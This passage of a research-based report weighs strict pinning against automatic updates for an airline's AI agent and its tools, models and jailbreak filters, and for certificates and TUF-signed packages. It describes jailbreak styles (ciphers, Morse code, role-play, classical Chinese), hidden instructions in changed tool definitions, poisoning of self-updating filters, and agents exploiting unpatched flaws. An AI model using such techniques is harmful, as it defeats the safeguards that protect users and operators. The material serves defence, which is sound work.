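Finally, the client has to check the tool list often enough to catch changes, but the server chooses the list's time-to-live, which is how long the client may reuse its copy. In a simulation with one decision every 30 seconds, a server set the time-to-live to five minutes and changed a tool's definition after the client had approved it. A client that followed this setting made nine calls before it noticed the change, while one that capped the time-to-live at one minute made one. Checking before every call prevented all such calls, but took twelve requests for the list instead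 of two.

### How often definitions change

If definitions hardly ever changed, pins would be easy to maintain but would seldom matter. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, a directory where developers list their servers. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. Kraishan classed 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while their meaning or destination changed. This category includes every reworded description, so it is much broader than the word "silent" suggests. Under the same name, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host.

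Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in any way and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. But Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. The servers that changed were 21% of the whole registry, close to Bharti's figure of 19% after 89 days.

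Both studies describe the directory entries, not the definitions that a model reads. The registry does not record tool definitions, and its description of a server can be at most 100 characters long. A supplier can rewrite all of a server's tools without changing its entry, or reword the entry without changing the tools. The figures therefore show that suppliers make changes often, but not how often the airline's pins would fail.

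They also don't show what share of changes is harmless. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves to a new host were routine, but did not investigate each one. The posts from Microsoft and Invariant Labs explain how an attack works but don't count real cases. Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The scanner could have missed disguised ones, but the result suggests that nearly all mismatches would be innocent. Even innocent mismatches aren't safe to ignore. Vercel warns that an ordinary update can add a delete function to a server that could only read data, or reword a description in a way that confuses the model.

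A tool can also change while its definition stays the same, and a hash of the definition cannot detect this. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with the servers' versions pinned. Seven tools began to give different responses. They propose recording a tool's responses at approval and later comparing them with its answers to a secret selection of the same inputs. In a trial where a tool had been swapped for one that behaved differently, this check reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16.

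### Pinning the model and testing its replacement

For models, strict pinning means naming a snapshot rather than an alias. If the airline uses an alias, the provider decides when passengers get a new model, and the airline's staff may learn of the change from complaints. If it names a snapshot, the staff can keep the old version in service while they test the new one, choose when to switch, and switch back for as long as the provider still offers the old snapshot.

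Many programmers don't pin the model version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, scanned 200 open-source programs that use language models and found unpinned model names in 72 of them (36%). The scanner flagged 2,472 places, more than for any of the other four bad practices it checked for, probably because programmers copy an alias from one call to the next. In later work, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues call the missing version a "protocol-level defect", but they define a code smell as a practice that weakens software without necessarily making it fail. The 36% is therefore the share of programs that were exposed to unreviewed changes, and some of those programs may never have been harmed by one.

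A snapshot gives the operator time to test, but somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes "compatibility gates" for this decision. The operator first writes a production contract, a list of measurable things the model must do. It then builds a set of test prompts for each risk category and runs each prompt several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The gate compares the results in each category with the contract. If any category falls short, the operator holds back the new model and reviews it.

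In one example, an assistant that writes code has to pass more than 95% of the tests on database tasks, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations. Separate scores matter because a new model can improve on average while getting worse at one task. With a single overall score, better database code could hide a formatting fault that stops the next program in the chain.

The three researchers tried the method by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks that required a strict data format varied more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped some of its output in extra fields. Code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change at the provider, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance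 could explain it. They used Claude's website, which did not let them choose an exact snapshot.

They admit that they chose the pass marks by intuition, and such marks can give the wrong result when a gate runs too few tests. If a gate runs 20 independent tests and requires more than 95% to pass, a single failure rejects the model. A model that passes 97% of such tests in the long run would still fail the gate 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46). A rule of zero violations has the opposite problem, because a model that breaks a rule once in every 100 attempts would get through 25 tests without a violation 78% of the time. An airline that wants to catch rare errors in refunds needs hundreds of tests on refunds alone.

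Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest another measure that could help a reviewer decide where to look. For each stored request x, the operator records what the old system did, g₁(x), and what the new one does, g₂(x). The possible outcomes are broad, such as answering, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The drift D is the probability that the two differ:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

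If the airline replays 200 old requests and 6 have a different outcome, its estimate of D is 3%. The new model may have handled some of those six better, so D alone doesn't show whether the model is good enough. Staff can read those six conversations instead of all 200. The airline would also need to check accuracy separately, because D misses new errors that don't change the outcome.

The best-known evidence for pinning models dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested whether code from GPT-4 would run exactly as the model returned it. Chishti and his co-authors report that the share of answers that ran fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Critics objected that formatting explained much of the fall. The June version tended to put marks around its code to separate it from ordinary text, and an answer with these marks failed the test even if the code inside was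 sound.

The criticism is fair, so the result is poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. It weakens the case for pinning less, because a program that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working in June, whatever the cause. Chishti and colleagues say the fall happened without a version change, while Abbas and colleagues cite the same study as a comparison of successive releases. The second description is more accurate and supports pinning better, because an operator who had pinned the March version could have kept it until the program was ready for the new format.

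A snapshot does not include the serving layer, so a customer who pins a snapshot can still experience faults there, like those that affected Claude in 2025.

### Old faults and frequent alarms

A pin preserves whatever the operator approved, including its faults. If a tool description contained a hidden instruction when it was reviewed, it will still match its hash at every later check. jkelly-dev1 notes that a match proves only that a tool is unchanged, not that it is safe. Likewise, a pinned model that was too generous with refunds when it was approved will stay too generous. Strict pinning therefore depends heavily on the quality of the first review. Trail of Bits lets users scan automatically for hidden instructions during that review, but such scans can miss some.

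Pins delay corrections to tools just as they delay fixes to packages. Suppose a badly worded tool description leads agents to cancel a whole family's trip when one person drops out, and the booking company corrects the wording. If an airline blocks changed tools, its agent can't cancel any bookings until someone reviews the change, which may be the next morning. If the airline keeps using the approved copy instead, the tool still works but has the faulty description.

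The other weakness is the person who has to approve the changes. Trail of Bits warns that if a server changes often, users may develop alert fatigue and start to miss signs of an attack or switch off the protection. The firm argues this from experience and gives no measurements. Bharti's figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that live definitions change about as often as registry entries do. About two descriptions per thousand entries changed each day, so an operator who pinned only the descriptions of ten servers would see a mismatch about every seven weeks. Pinning every field of the entry would catch more attacks, but it would also raise the number of mismatches to about one a week.

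A security team can handle one alarm a week, but attacks may be so rare that the team never sees one. If one mismatch in a thousand were malicious, a reviewer who handled one mismatch a week would see an attack about once every nineteen years on average, and would have little reason to keep reading the alarms carefully. HPKP did not have this problem because browsers gave visitors no way to continue after a mismatch.

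Some measures reduce the work of reviewing changes. Trail of Bits suggests that security engineers review changes centrally if servers change often, so that individual users don't have to. A reviewer who sees the old and new text side by side can dismiss a spelling correction in seconds. A small share of servers causes most of the changes, so an operator can also avoid the servers that change most. Bharti found that new entries change more than older ones.

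Vercel's program goes further and removes the alarm by copying the tool definitions into the operator's own code, where they change only when a programmer updates them and a colleague reviews the edit. The supplier's new wording doesn't reach the model, so nobody has to respond to it on the day it appears. But the agent's calls still go to the live server. If the booking company renames a tool or makes a new input compulsory, those calls will fail, and passengers won't be able to look up their bookings until the airline updates its copy.

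## The case for taking updates as they arrive

The opposite of strict pinning is to accept each change as soon as the supplier releases it. The airline's program then calls the model by an alias, installs new package versions automatically and loads whatever definitions the tool server sends. Supporters argue that attackers keep finding new methods, that most operators install fixes late, and that a provider can repair a central system for all its customers at once. The evidence for accepting updates immediately is strongest in the case of software packages and the filters that screen a model's input.

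### From a published fix to an attack

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches tracks how organisations handle flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine (2026) attributes this partly to organisations having 50% more critical flaws to patch. It also notes that the data end in October 2025, before this year's advances in AI.

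Attackers are much faster. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. No update policy can stop attacks that come before a patch exists, but more attackers often follow. In a 2025 case involving Microsoft's SharePoint software, at least two groups attacked before the patches came out and three more did so afterwards. Customers who patched at once had a defence against the later three.

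The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the government list fell from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 also found that attackers exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, and that exploited flaws accounted for 7% of break-ins, compared with 43.9% for valid accounts that lacked a second login step. Most updates therefore never stop an attack, but an operator can't tell in advance which ones will.

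A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the supplier repaired and then attack anyone still running the old one. *CyberBinGym* (2026) says this work used to take experts days or weeks, and proposes a benchmark for how well AI agents can do it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recounts a test from some years ago by Kang and colleagues, in which one GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of disclosed but unpatched flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. *SoK* (2026) cites an October 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI titled *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can watch for misuse.

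The airline's agent depends on open-source packages, whose fixes usually become public before anyone announces the flaws. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 published flaws with patches on GitHub and found that developers had committed the fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. During that time, an attacker can learn of the flaw by reading the code changes, while an operator who waits for the announcement doesn't know there is anything to install. If the airline then took Verizon's median of 43 days to install the fix, its agent would run the flawed version for about two months after the fix became public. Automatic installation would shorten this, but only from the day the package's developers publish a new release, which can be later than the commit.

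### Where a provider makes a repair

The model's provider can often act faster than a package author because it runs the system itself. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids) that works on the model behind the airline's agent. The provider can respond at four layers, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Layer | What the provider does | Does the fix reach an airline that has pinned a snapshot? |
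| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter or classifier | Blocks messages that resemble the jailbreak | Yes, if the airline's requests pass through that filter |
| System prompt | Adds an instruction for the model | Only if the provider adds its own text to customers' requests |
| Routing | Sends suspicious requests to another model, or points an alias back to an older snapshot | The first can, the second does not |
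| Retraining | Changes the weights | Not until the airline moves to the new snapshot |

A filter is quick to change because it is small and separate from the model. An extra instruction needs no training, but it also goes into requests that have nothing to do with the jailbreak, so the provider has to check that it doesn't make ordinary answers worse. Routing requires a second model that is good enough and has spare capacity. Retraining takes longest. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that it takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

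Pinning a snapshot of a hosted model delays only the slowest kind of repair. It slows repairs more for the parts the airline runs itself. If the airline has installed its own copy of a filter and fixed the version, the provider cannot repair that copy.

### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that defences meant to resist every jailbreak have a poor record, and that attackers broke some of them within hours of release. They suggest that a provider instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it first appears.

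They tested this with six attack strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that read incoming messages. For each strategy, the defender saw a few successful attacks. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations, which used the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The researchers used the originals, the imitations and a set of harmless messages to update the defence in five ways:

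- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- retraining the filter
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the messages
- showing the filter the most similar known attacks each time it judges a message
- adding a sentence to the user's message that neutralises the attack.

The updated defences were tested on new attacks of the same kind and on altered ones. For one attack strategy, for example, the defender was first given harmful requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or as character codes, and then requests in Morse code.

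Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered ones. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold for attacks of the same kinds, but lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. Every method made the system refuse more harmless messages, though retraining the filter added the fewest refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably partly because the harmless messages in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data.

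The method also needs someone to notice the first attacks, and the experiment assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer after sending it. This requirement favours a central provider, which sees the traffic of thousands of customers. The method does not protect the first victims, but it lets such a provider protect the airline from an attack that first appeared elsewhere.

### How quickly a frozen filter ages

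Piet and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak filter works over time without updates. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023, trained a filter on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels. With the filter set to wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless messages, weekly retraining cut the missed share from 4% to 0.3%.

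This self-training works only while jailbreaks change gradually enough for the filter to detect most new variants. Piet and colleagues found that a wholly new kind of attack defeats it. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or adapt to it, and their data come from the early days of jailbreaking, when people shared popular prompts on public websites.

More recent evidence comes from a filter in commercial use. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that updates the filter sold by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Sangfor released one version on 30 March 2026, and by June its staff had identified 15 kinds of threat that the filter needed to learn. The paper reports six in detail, using the F1 score:

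F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful messages the filter caught, FP is the number of harmless messages it flagged, and FN is the number of harmful messages it missed. A perfect filter scores 100.

| New threat | Version of 30 March | First version trained on the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 |
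| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84 | 98 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58 | 97 |

The researchers chose these threats because the filter had missed them, so the low scores don't show how well an average filter works as it gets older. On six general test sets, the March version did about as well as its successors. A frozen filter still catches old threats but misses some new ones. It can also block too much. The March version missed 57% of the harmful gambling requests but flagged 67% of the harmless role-play messages. An airline that refused this update would have kept turning away legitimate customers.

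Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Before the system existed, Sangfor's team could handle at most three or four new threats a month. In two months the system handled 14 of the 15 new threats, and staff took over the last, an attack written in a language with little training data. A customer who reviewed each new version for a month would therefore have been several versions behind for most of that spring.

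### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

The web has a close parallel in certificates that a client has pinned but a CA must revoke quickly. A bank, for example, can write its server's certificate into its phone app. If the certificate changes, the app stops working until the bank releases a new version and each customer installs it. DigiCert notes that a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its key is stolen, but sites using HPKP commonly pinned that key for 60 days. Cloudflare's *Avoiding downtime* reports that pins now cause more outages than before, because CAs replace their certificates and intermediates more often. In a notice to customers, DigiCert (2020) strongly discouraged pinning and said it would not accept pins as a reason to delay a revocation.

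Four years later DigiCert had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates. DigiCert sometimes checks that an applicant controls a domain by having them add a random value to the domain's public records. In one variant of this check, the value must begin with an underscore so that it cannot match a real domain name. DigiCert's system had omitted the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant validations. DigiCert (2024) called the chance of such a match practically negligible, but industry rules still required it to revoke the certificates within 24 hours.

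The public incident report *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024) records that the company finished revoking 83,267 certificates on 3 August, five days after it warned customers on the evening of 29 July. Some customers mistook the warning for a phishing email. One customer obtained a court order that protected its 72 certificates. When word spread that DigiCert might allow delays in exceptional circumstances, about 500 requests arrived, and the company postponed revocation for the whole batch because it couldn't sort the requests in time.

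In the discussion below the report, one participant suggested several measures against pinning. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert replied that some customers pinned certificates, but that this "was not a reason for the delay". He blamed the lack of automation, saying that most customers still replaced certificates by hand and that many who had automated the job used software that a CA could not prompt to renew early.

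Hollebeek's answer doesn't quite settle the matter, because DigiCert revoked the certificates without first reviewing the 500 requests and later doubted that customers' stated reasons were reliable. Customers also had little to gain from mentioning pins, since DigiCert had already refused to accept them as an excuse. Still, nobody in the discussion gave an example of a pin causing the delay, so the incident is poor evidence against pinning and better evidence that operators are slow. Most of these customers could not replace a certificate in a day, even with a warning, a deadline and the certainty of an outage if they did nothing.

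### A hosted snapshot has an end date

An operator that pins a hosted model can put off an update only for as long as the provider serves the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also included a promise of as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the November version omits it.

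On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that the GPT-5 snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 would stop working on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in its name. The alias gpt-5 stops working on the same day, so customers who never pinned a snapshot also have to edit their code. During the notice period, OpenAI changed its recommended replacement from gpt-5.6-sol in August to gpt-6.1-sol by November, so an airline that started its tests early may have approved a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. OpenAI does not always give six months' notice either, since it gave three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

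Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. In 2025 Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Every retirement date it announced in 2026 was 60 to 62 days after the notice. For example, it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in the model's name. For newer models Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5, which lets operators plan further ahead.

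Settings can disappear too. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that contains temperature, top_p or top_k, which let customers control how the model picks its next word. An airline that had fixed those values for consistency must drop them when it moves to that version. OpenAI has closed its Evals platform, where customers could store tests for their models, and directed customers to another product. An operator might therefore have had to move its tests in the same months it needed them to check a new model.

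These rules weaken strict pinning as a long-term policy for hosted models and give operators a reason to update before the last day. An airline that skips several releases and then moves under a 60-day deadline has to test all the accumulated changes at once, and it can't go back if it finds a problem after the old version is shut down. Anthropic advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date and to switch as soon as possible. OpenAI includes the date in the model list that programs can request, which makes it easy to track. A customer who needs more time can ask OpenAI's sales team about paying for dedicated capacity after the shutdown, though OpenAI offers this only in some cases.

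### Trusting whoever sends the update

An operator that installs updates without examining them relies on the supplier's testing. The DigiCert fault shows the risk, because an update introduced it. In August 2019 the company began to replace its old validation software, which had added the underscore automatically, but one path through the new system did not add it. DigiCert's staff reviewed and tested the change before release, but they tested whether each procedure worked and did not check the form of the random value. The fault lasted nearly five years, until a redesign meant to make the system easier to use happened to remove it in June 2024. DigiCert found out about the old certificates only after an outsider asked questions.

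Even a well-tested update can break something the supplier doesn't know about. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes, which are safeguards that read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. An operator with access to a model's internals might build such a probe and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If a new release then replaces the model, the same prompts produce different internal activity and the probe's scores shift. The probe may flag at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, or at most half as many, in which case it has become more permissive than the operator intended. The probe and its threshold haven't changed, so the operator believes it still flags 1%. Updating the model automatically is risky in such a system unless the probe is also recalibrated.

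The supplier's judgement matters as well as its competence. One of the six threats that Sangfor's filter learned to block was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. A foreign customer may not share a Chinese company's view of which territorial claims are false, but with automatic updates the customer would start enforcing that view without having decided to. People are less likely to disagree in this way about a fix to a software package, because nearly everyone agrees that it corrects a real flaw.

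Central repair also carries a risk, because an attacker who stole the signing key could reach every customer who installs updates automatically. Attackers could also corrupt filters that learn from outside material. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that searches for newly published collections of attacks every week or month and adds them to its knowledge without human review. An attacker could publish a collection that labelled ordinary refund requests as jailbreaks, to try to make the filter block them.

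For this reason, Ming and colleagues kept a human step in Sangfor's process, in which staff must confirm that a threat is real before the system learns from it. The system then releases the new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could in theory add up over many rounds, but they did not over the six rounds in the paper.

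*Persona Guardrail* (2026) goes further. In its system, new attacks and errors prompt an investigation but never change the active policy automatically. A separate program groups the errors and proposes changes to a draft, which the developers test on examples not used to write it. They keep all variants of an attack campaign together, either for writing or for testing, because a draft written with one variant would score misleadingly well on the others. This takes time, but it can take much less than the weeks operators usually need. Sangfor's staff confirmed a threat and prepared the examples in about two hours.

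## The case for pins that expire and can be replaced

Google removed HPKP from Chrome but kept the browser's built-in pins for its own sites, which had exposed the false DigiNotar certificate. Chrome 106, released in September 2022, began enforcing them by default on Android phones as well. In the post explaining the change, Google also warned that key pinning "can be brittle, and is rarely worth the risks". The company accepts the risks for its own sites because it can replace a wrong pin quickly and Chrome stops enforcing pins that nobody has renewed. An operator who takes this middle position uses pins but decides in advance how each one will expire and who can replace it.

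### How Chrome's built-in pins work

Chrome runs most of the code that handles web pages in sandboxes, isolated processes that can do little damage if an attacker takes them over. One central process runs outside the sandboxes with much wider powers. Google wrote most of Chrome in C and C++, where a small memory error can let an attacker run their own code, so it allows the central process to read only data that provably comes from Google. Any trusted CA could certify a false Google server, so Chrome does not rely on an ordinary certificate alone and also checks the server's keys against its pin list.

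Each copy of Chrome's pin list carries a timestamp, and Chrome enforces the pins only while the list is less than ten weeks old. After that, it makes only the ordinary certificate check, "so that clients broken by bad pins are not broken forever" (Stark 2022, *Changes to Chromium’s public key pinning implementation*).

Chrome used to count the ten weeks from the date the browser was compiled. A browser compiled from year-old source code would therefore have enforced year-old pins for another ten weeks. On Android, the compile date didn't reliably show how old the pins were, so Google did not enforce them there. Chrome now counts from a timestamp on the pin list itself, which an automatic job renews every day in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

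Google also pins a backup key, as HPKP required sites to do, and recommends a fallback for clients that have no usable pins when they start.

The most important safeguard is a separate channel for replacing the list. Previously, Google had to release a new version of Chrome to change a pin. It now also sends the list through the component updater, which delivers data to installed copies of Chrome without a new version or a restart. Google signs the data, and Chrome checks the signature with a built-in public key, so it can verify a new list without relying on the pins being replaced. The same component carries Chrome's root store, and root store changes usually reach users within a day.

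If Google pinned the wrong key for Gmail, most Chrome users would probably get a corrected pin list in about a day. A computer that could not receive the new list would be locked out of Gmail until its old list expired at ten weeks. Smashing Magazine had no separate way to send browsers a correction, and its readers could be locked out for up to a year.

Google says pinning suits privileged communication between a client and a server when the same organisation runs both, as with browsers, automatic software updates and package managers. Google can start using a new key and add it to Chrome's list of pins at the same time. It thinks individual websites would struggle to manage all these safeguards, and gives that as the reason for HPKP's removal. Stark tells companies that build their own browsers from Chromium to ask the owners of the pinned domains before enforcing the list, since the owners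 agreed to pinning in Chrome and may not know about other browsers.

An airline's phone app that connects to the airline's own server meets Google's condition. The connection between the airline's agent and the booking company meets it only if the booking company agrees to announce new keys before using them.

### When Firefox's pins expired too early

A pin that fails open stops protecting users when it expires, and they get no sign that anything has changed. This happened to Firefox in September 2016. Mozilla had built pins into the browser for the server that delivers updates to add-ons, the small programs users install to extend Firefox. Mozilla (2016) reported that these pins expired on 3 September in version 45.3 of the Extended Support Release (ESR), its long-term edition, and on 10 September in the regular Firefox 48. Mozilla released repaired versions on 20 September, so the protection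 was off for 17 days in the long-term edition and 10 days in the regular one.

In a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, a user posting as esmedudoit described an attack that the lapse allowed. The attacker writes a malicious add-on and has Mozilla's automated process sign it. The attacker then gets a false certificate for the add-on server from any CA that Firefox trusts, intercepts the victim's connection, and sends the malicious add-on in place of an update to an add-on the victim already uses. With working pins, Firefox would have rejected the false certificate.

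The danger was greatest for users of Tor Browser, a version of Firefox ESR for people who need anonymity. The browser comes with add-ons installed, so every user was exposed, and some users have governments as opponents. Mozilla knew of no malicious certificates and noted that an attacker would have to hack or compel a CA to get one. The researcher who first described the attack, movrcx, estimated that a mass attack on Tor users would cost about $100,000, SecurityWeek reported. Representatives of the Tor Project, which makes the browser, at first mocked the scenario. A few days later another researcher, Ryan Duff, confirmed that the attack worked.

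Mozilla meant the pins to last about 90 days, with an automatic job that moved the expiry date forward every week. The job had stopped working for the ESR. Mozilla's engineers soon found that the pins' lifetime was also too short for the release schedule, and that the pins in the next two regular versions would expire too unless somebody changed them.

| Version | Pins expire | Next version due | Time without pins |
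| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESR 45.3 | 3 September | 20 September | 17 days |
| Firefox 48 | 10 September | 20 September | 10 days |
| Firefox 49, as first planned | 5 November | 8 November | 3 days |
| Firefox 50, as first planned | 17 December | 24 January | 38 days |

The condition that Mozilla had missed is simple. If the pins have L days left when a version comes out, the next version follows after G days, its release can slip by D days, and users take up to U days to install it, the pins protect everyone without a break only if

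L > G + D + U

Mozilla's engineers traced the original limit to a time when releases always came six weeks apart. By 2016 a release could slip by a week or more.

Mozilla gave the built-in pins in Firefox 49 and ESR 45.4 later expiry dates. For people who had not yet updated, it switched on HPKP at the add-on server. Firefox contacts that server every day to look for add-on updates, so each successful check would store fresh pins. Mozilla thus repaired the lapse in its built-in pins with HPKP, which Google proposed to abandon a year later. Mozilla's engineers also opened tasks to lengthen the expiry period permanently, build a tool that warns when pins will expire before the next release, sign the update information itself, and check that a downloaded package belongs to the add-on it replaces. The last two measures would protect users even when pins fail.

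On the Tor Project's bug tracker, a contributor called mancha went further and proposed deleting the expiry check from Tor Browser. Mozilla had capped the life of its pins so that sites could not lock themselves out, but mancha argued that Tor Browser is "security infrastructure above all else". In mancha's view, an expiry date could only hurt people who update the browser regularly, because they would never have old pins anyway.

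This argument is persuasive for users who would rather lose access to a site than risk interception by a government. It also applies to deliberate attacks, which are more worrying than Mozilla's accident. If a browser stops enforcing pins once they expire, an attacker who can block a computer's updates only has to wait. Against Chrome, the attacker would have to block both new versions and new pin lists for ten weeks.

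Pins without an expiry date could stop users from getting the update that replaces them. Mozilla had pinned the keys of the servers that send out new versions of Firefox. If it changed those keys, someone who opened an old copy after a long break might be unable to download the version with the new pins automatically, and would have to find and install it by hand.

### How The Update Framework handles expiry

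The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for delivering software updates. When a TUF client finds that its update metadata has expired, it reports an error and refuses to install anything based on that metadata. The software already on the machine keeps running, so the expiry blocks new files without shutting down the service.

TUF divides update approval among four roles, each with its own keys. The specification now calls the third role "snapshot", but early documents called it "release", a name that avoids confusion with snapshots of AI models.

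| Role | What its keys sign | How often it signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Rarely |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | When a file changes |
| Release | The current version number of the targets list | When the targets list changes |
| Timestamp | The current version number of the release file | Often, even if nothing has changed |

The client starts with a copy of the root file, which comes with the program. It accepts a new file for a role only if three conditions hold:

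- At least t of the role's n keys have signed it. The root file sets t, the threshold, for each role.
- Its version number is no lower than the last one the client accepted for that role.
- Its expiry date has not passed.

In an early guide, The Update Framework advised operators to keep the root key offline but said the timestamp key could stay on a server that signs automatically. With this arrangement, the key most likely to be stolen is the one that can do the least harm.

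For example, the airline's agent uses a package called booking-client, and its program checks for updates every hour. Each timestamp file expires after 24 hours.

1. At noon on Monday the program downloads timestamp file 40. This names release file 12, which names targets list 7, which contains the hash of booking-client 1.4.
2. At three o'clock the package's author fixes a security flaw and publishes booking-client 1.5. The repository signs targets list 8, release file 13 and timestamp file 41.
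3. An attacker who controls the airline's connection hides the new files and keeps sending timestamp file 40. Its signature is valid and its number is no lower than the stored one, so the program concludes that there is nothing new.
4. At noon on Tuesday timestamp file 40 expires. The program rejects it and alerts the airline's engineers, who connect by another route. They receive timestamp file 42, signed that morning, and install version 1.5.
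5. The attacker returns and offers the old files again, hoping to bring back version 1.4 and its flaw. The program rejects timestamp file 40 because it has already accepted 42.
6. The attacker tries the genuine timestamp file 42 with the old release file 12. The program rejects this too, because timestamp file 42 names release file 13.

Step 3 is a freeze attack, in the terminology of The Update Framework (TUF), and step 5 is a rollback attack. An ordinary signature stops neither, because the old files carry genuine signatures. The expiry date kept the freeze from going unnoticed for more than a day, though it did not prevent the freeze itself. An early version of the TUF specification says that someone who controls the connection can always block updates. The part its designers could control was "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed".

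The timestamp works as a heartbeat, because the repository has to keep signing it even when nothing changes. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the open-source software signing project Sigstore, calls this by far the most controversial part of TUF and says that it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". It also takes work to run. If the signing job stops, as Mozilla's did, every client will raise an alarm and refuse updates within a day. That is inconvenient, but somebody will notice the failure, whereas outsiders had to find Mozilla's lapse.

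A thief who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze by signing new timestamps for an old release file. This works only until the release file expires, and the thief still can't approve a malicious package, because that requires the targets keys. A thief with several keys can also carry out what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, which pushes a version number far beyond its real value. If the airline's program accepted release file 2,000,000, it would reject the genuine release file 14 as old. When the root file replaces the stolen timestamp or release keys, the client deletes its stored timestamp and release files, so it no longer checks new files against the inflated version numbers.

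Replacing a root key is more delicate, because the root file lists which other keys a client should trust. *Tool release metadata*, the documentation for a TUF system from FINOS, a group that develops open-source software for finance, describes the procedure. A client that trusts root file N requests only N + 1. Enough of the old root keys must have signed the new file to show that the previous holders agreed to the change, and enough of the new ones must have signed it to show that somebody holds them. HPKP had no check that somebody held the new keys. A client that missed several changes works through them one at a time, and the FINOS client stops after 32 in one session.

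With five root keys and a threshold of three, the holders can lose two keys and still replace them, and a thief needs three to take over. If each key had a 5% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief got at least three would be

C(5,3) × 0.05³ × 0.95² + C(5,4) × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The real figure depends on keeping the keys properly apart. The intruder at DigiNotar took over all eight of its certificate servers, and five keys on that network would have been little safer than one. If a thief does reach the threshold, TUF itself can't repair the damage, and the operator has to deliver a new root file some other way.

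### How ICANN changed the DNS root key

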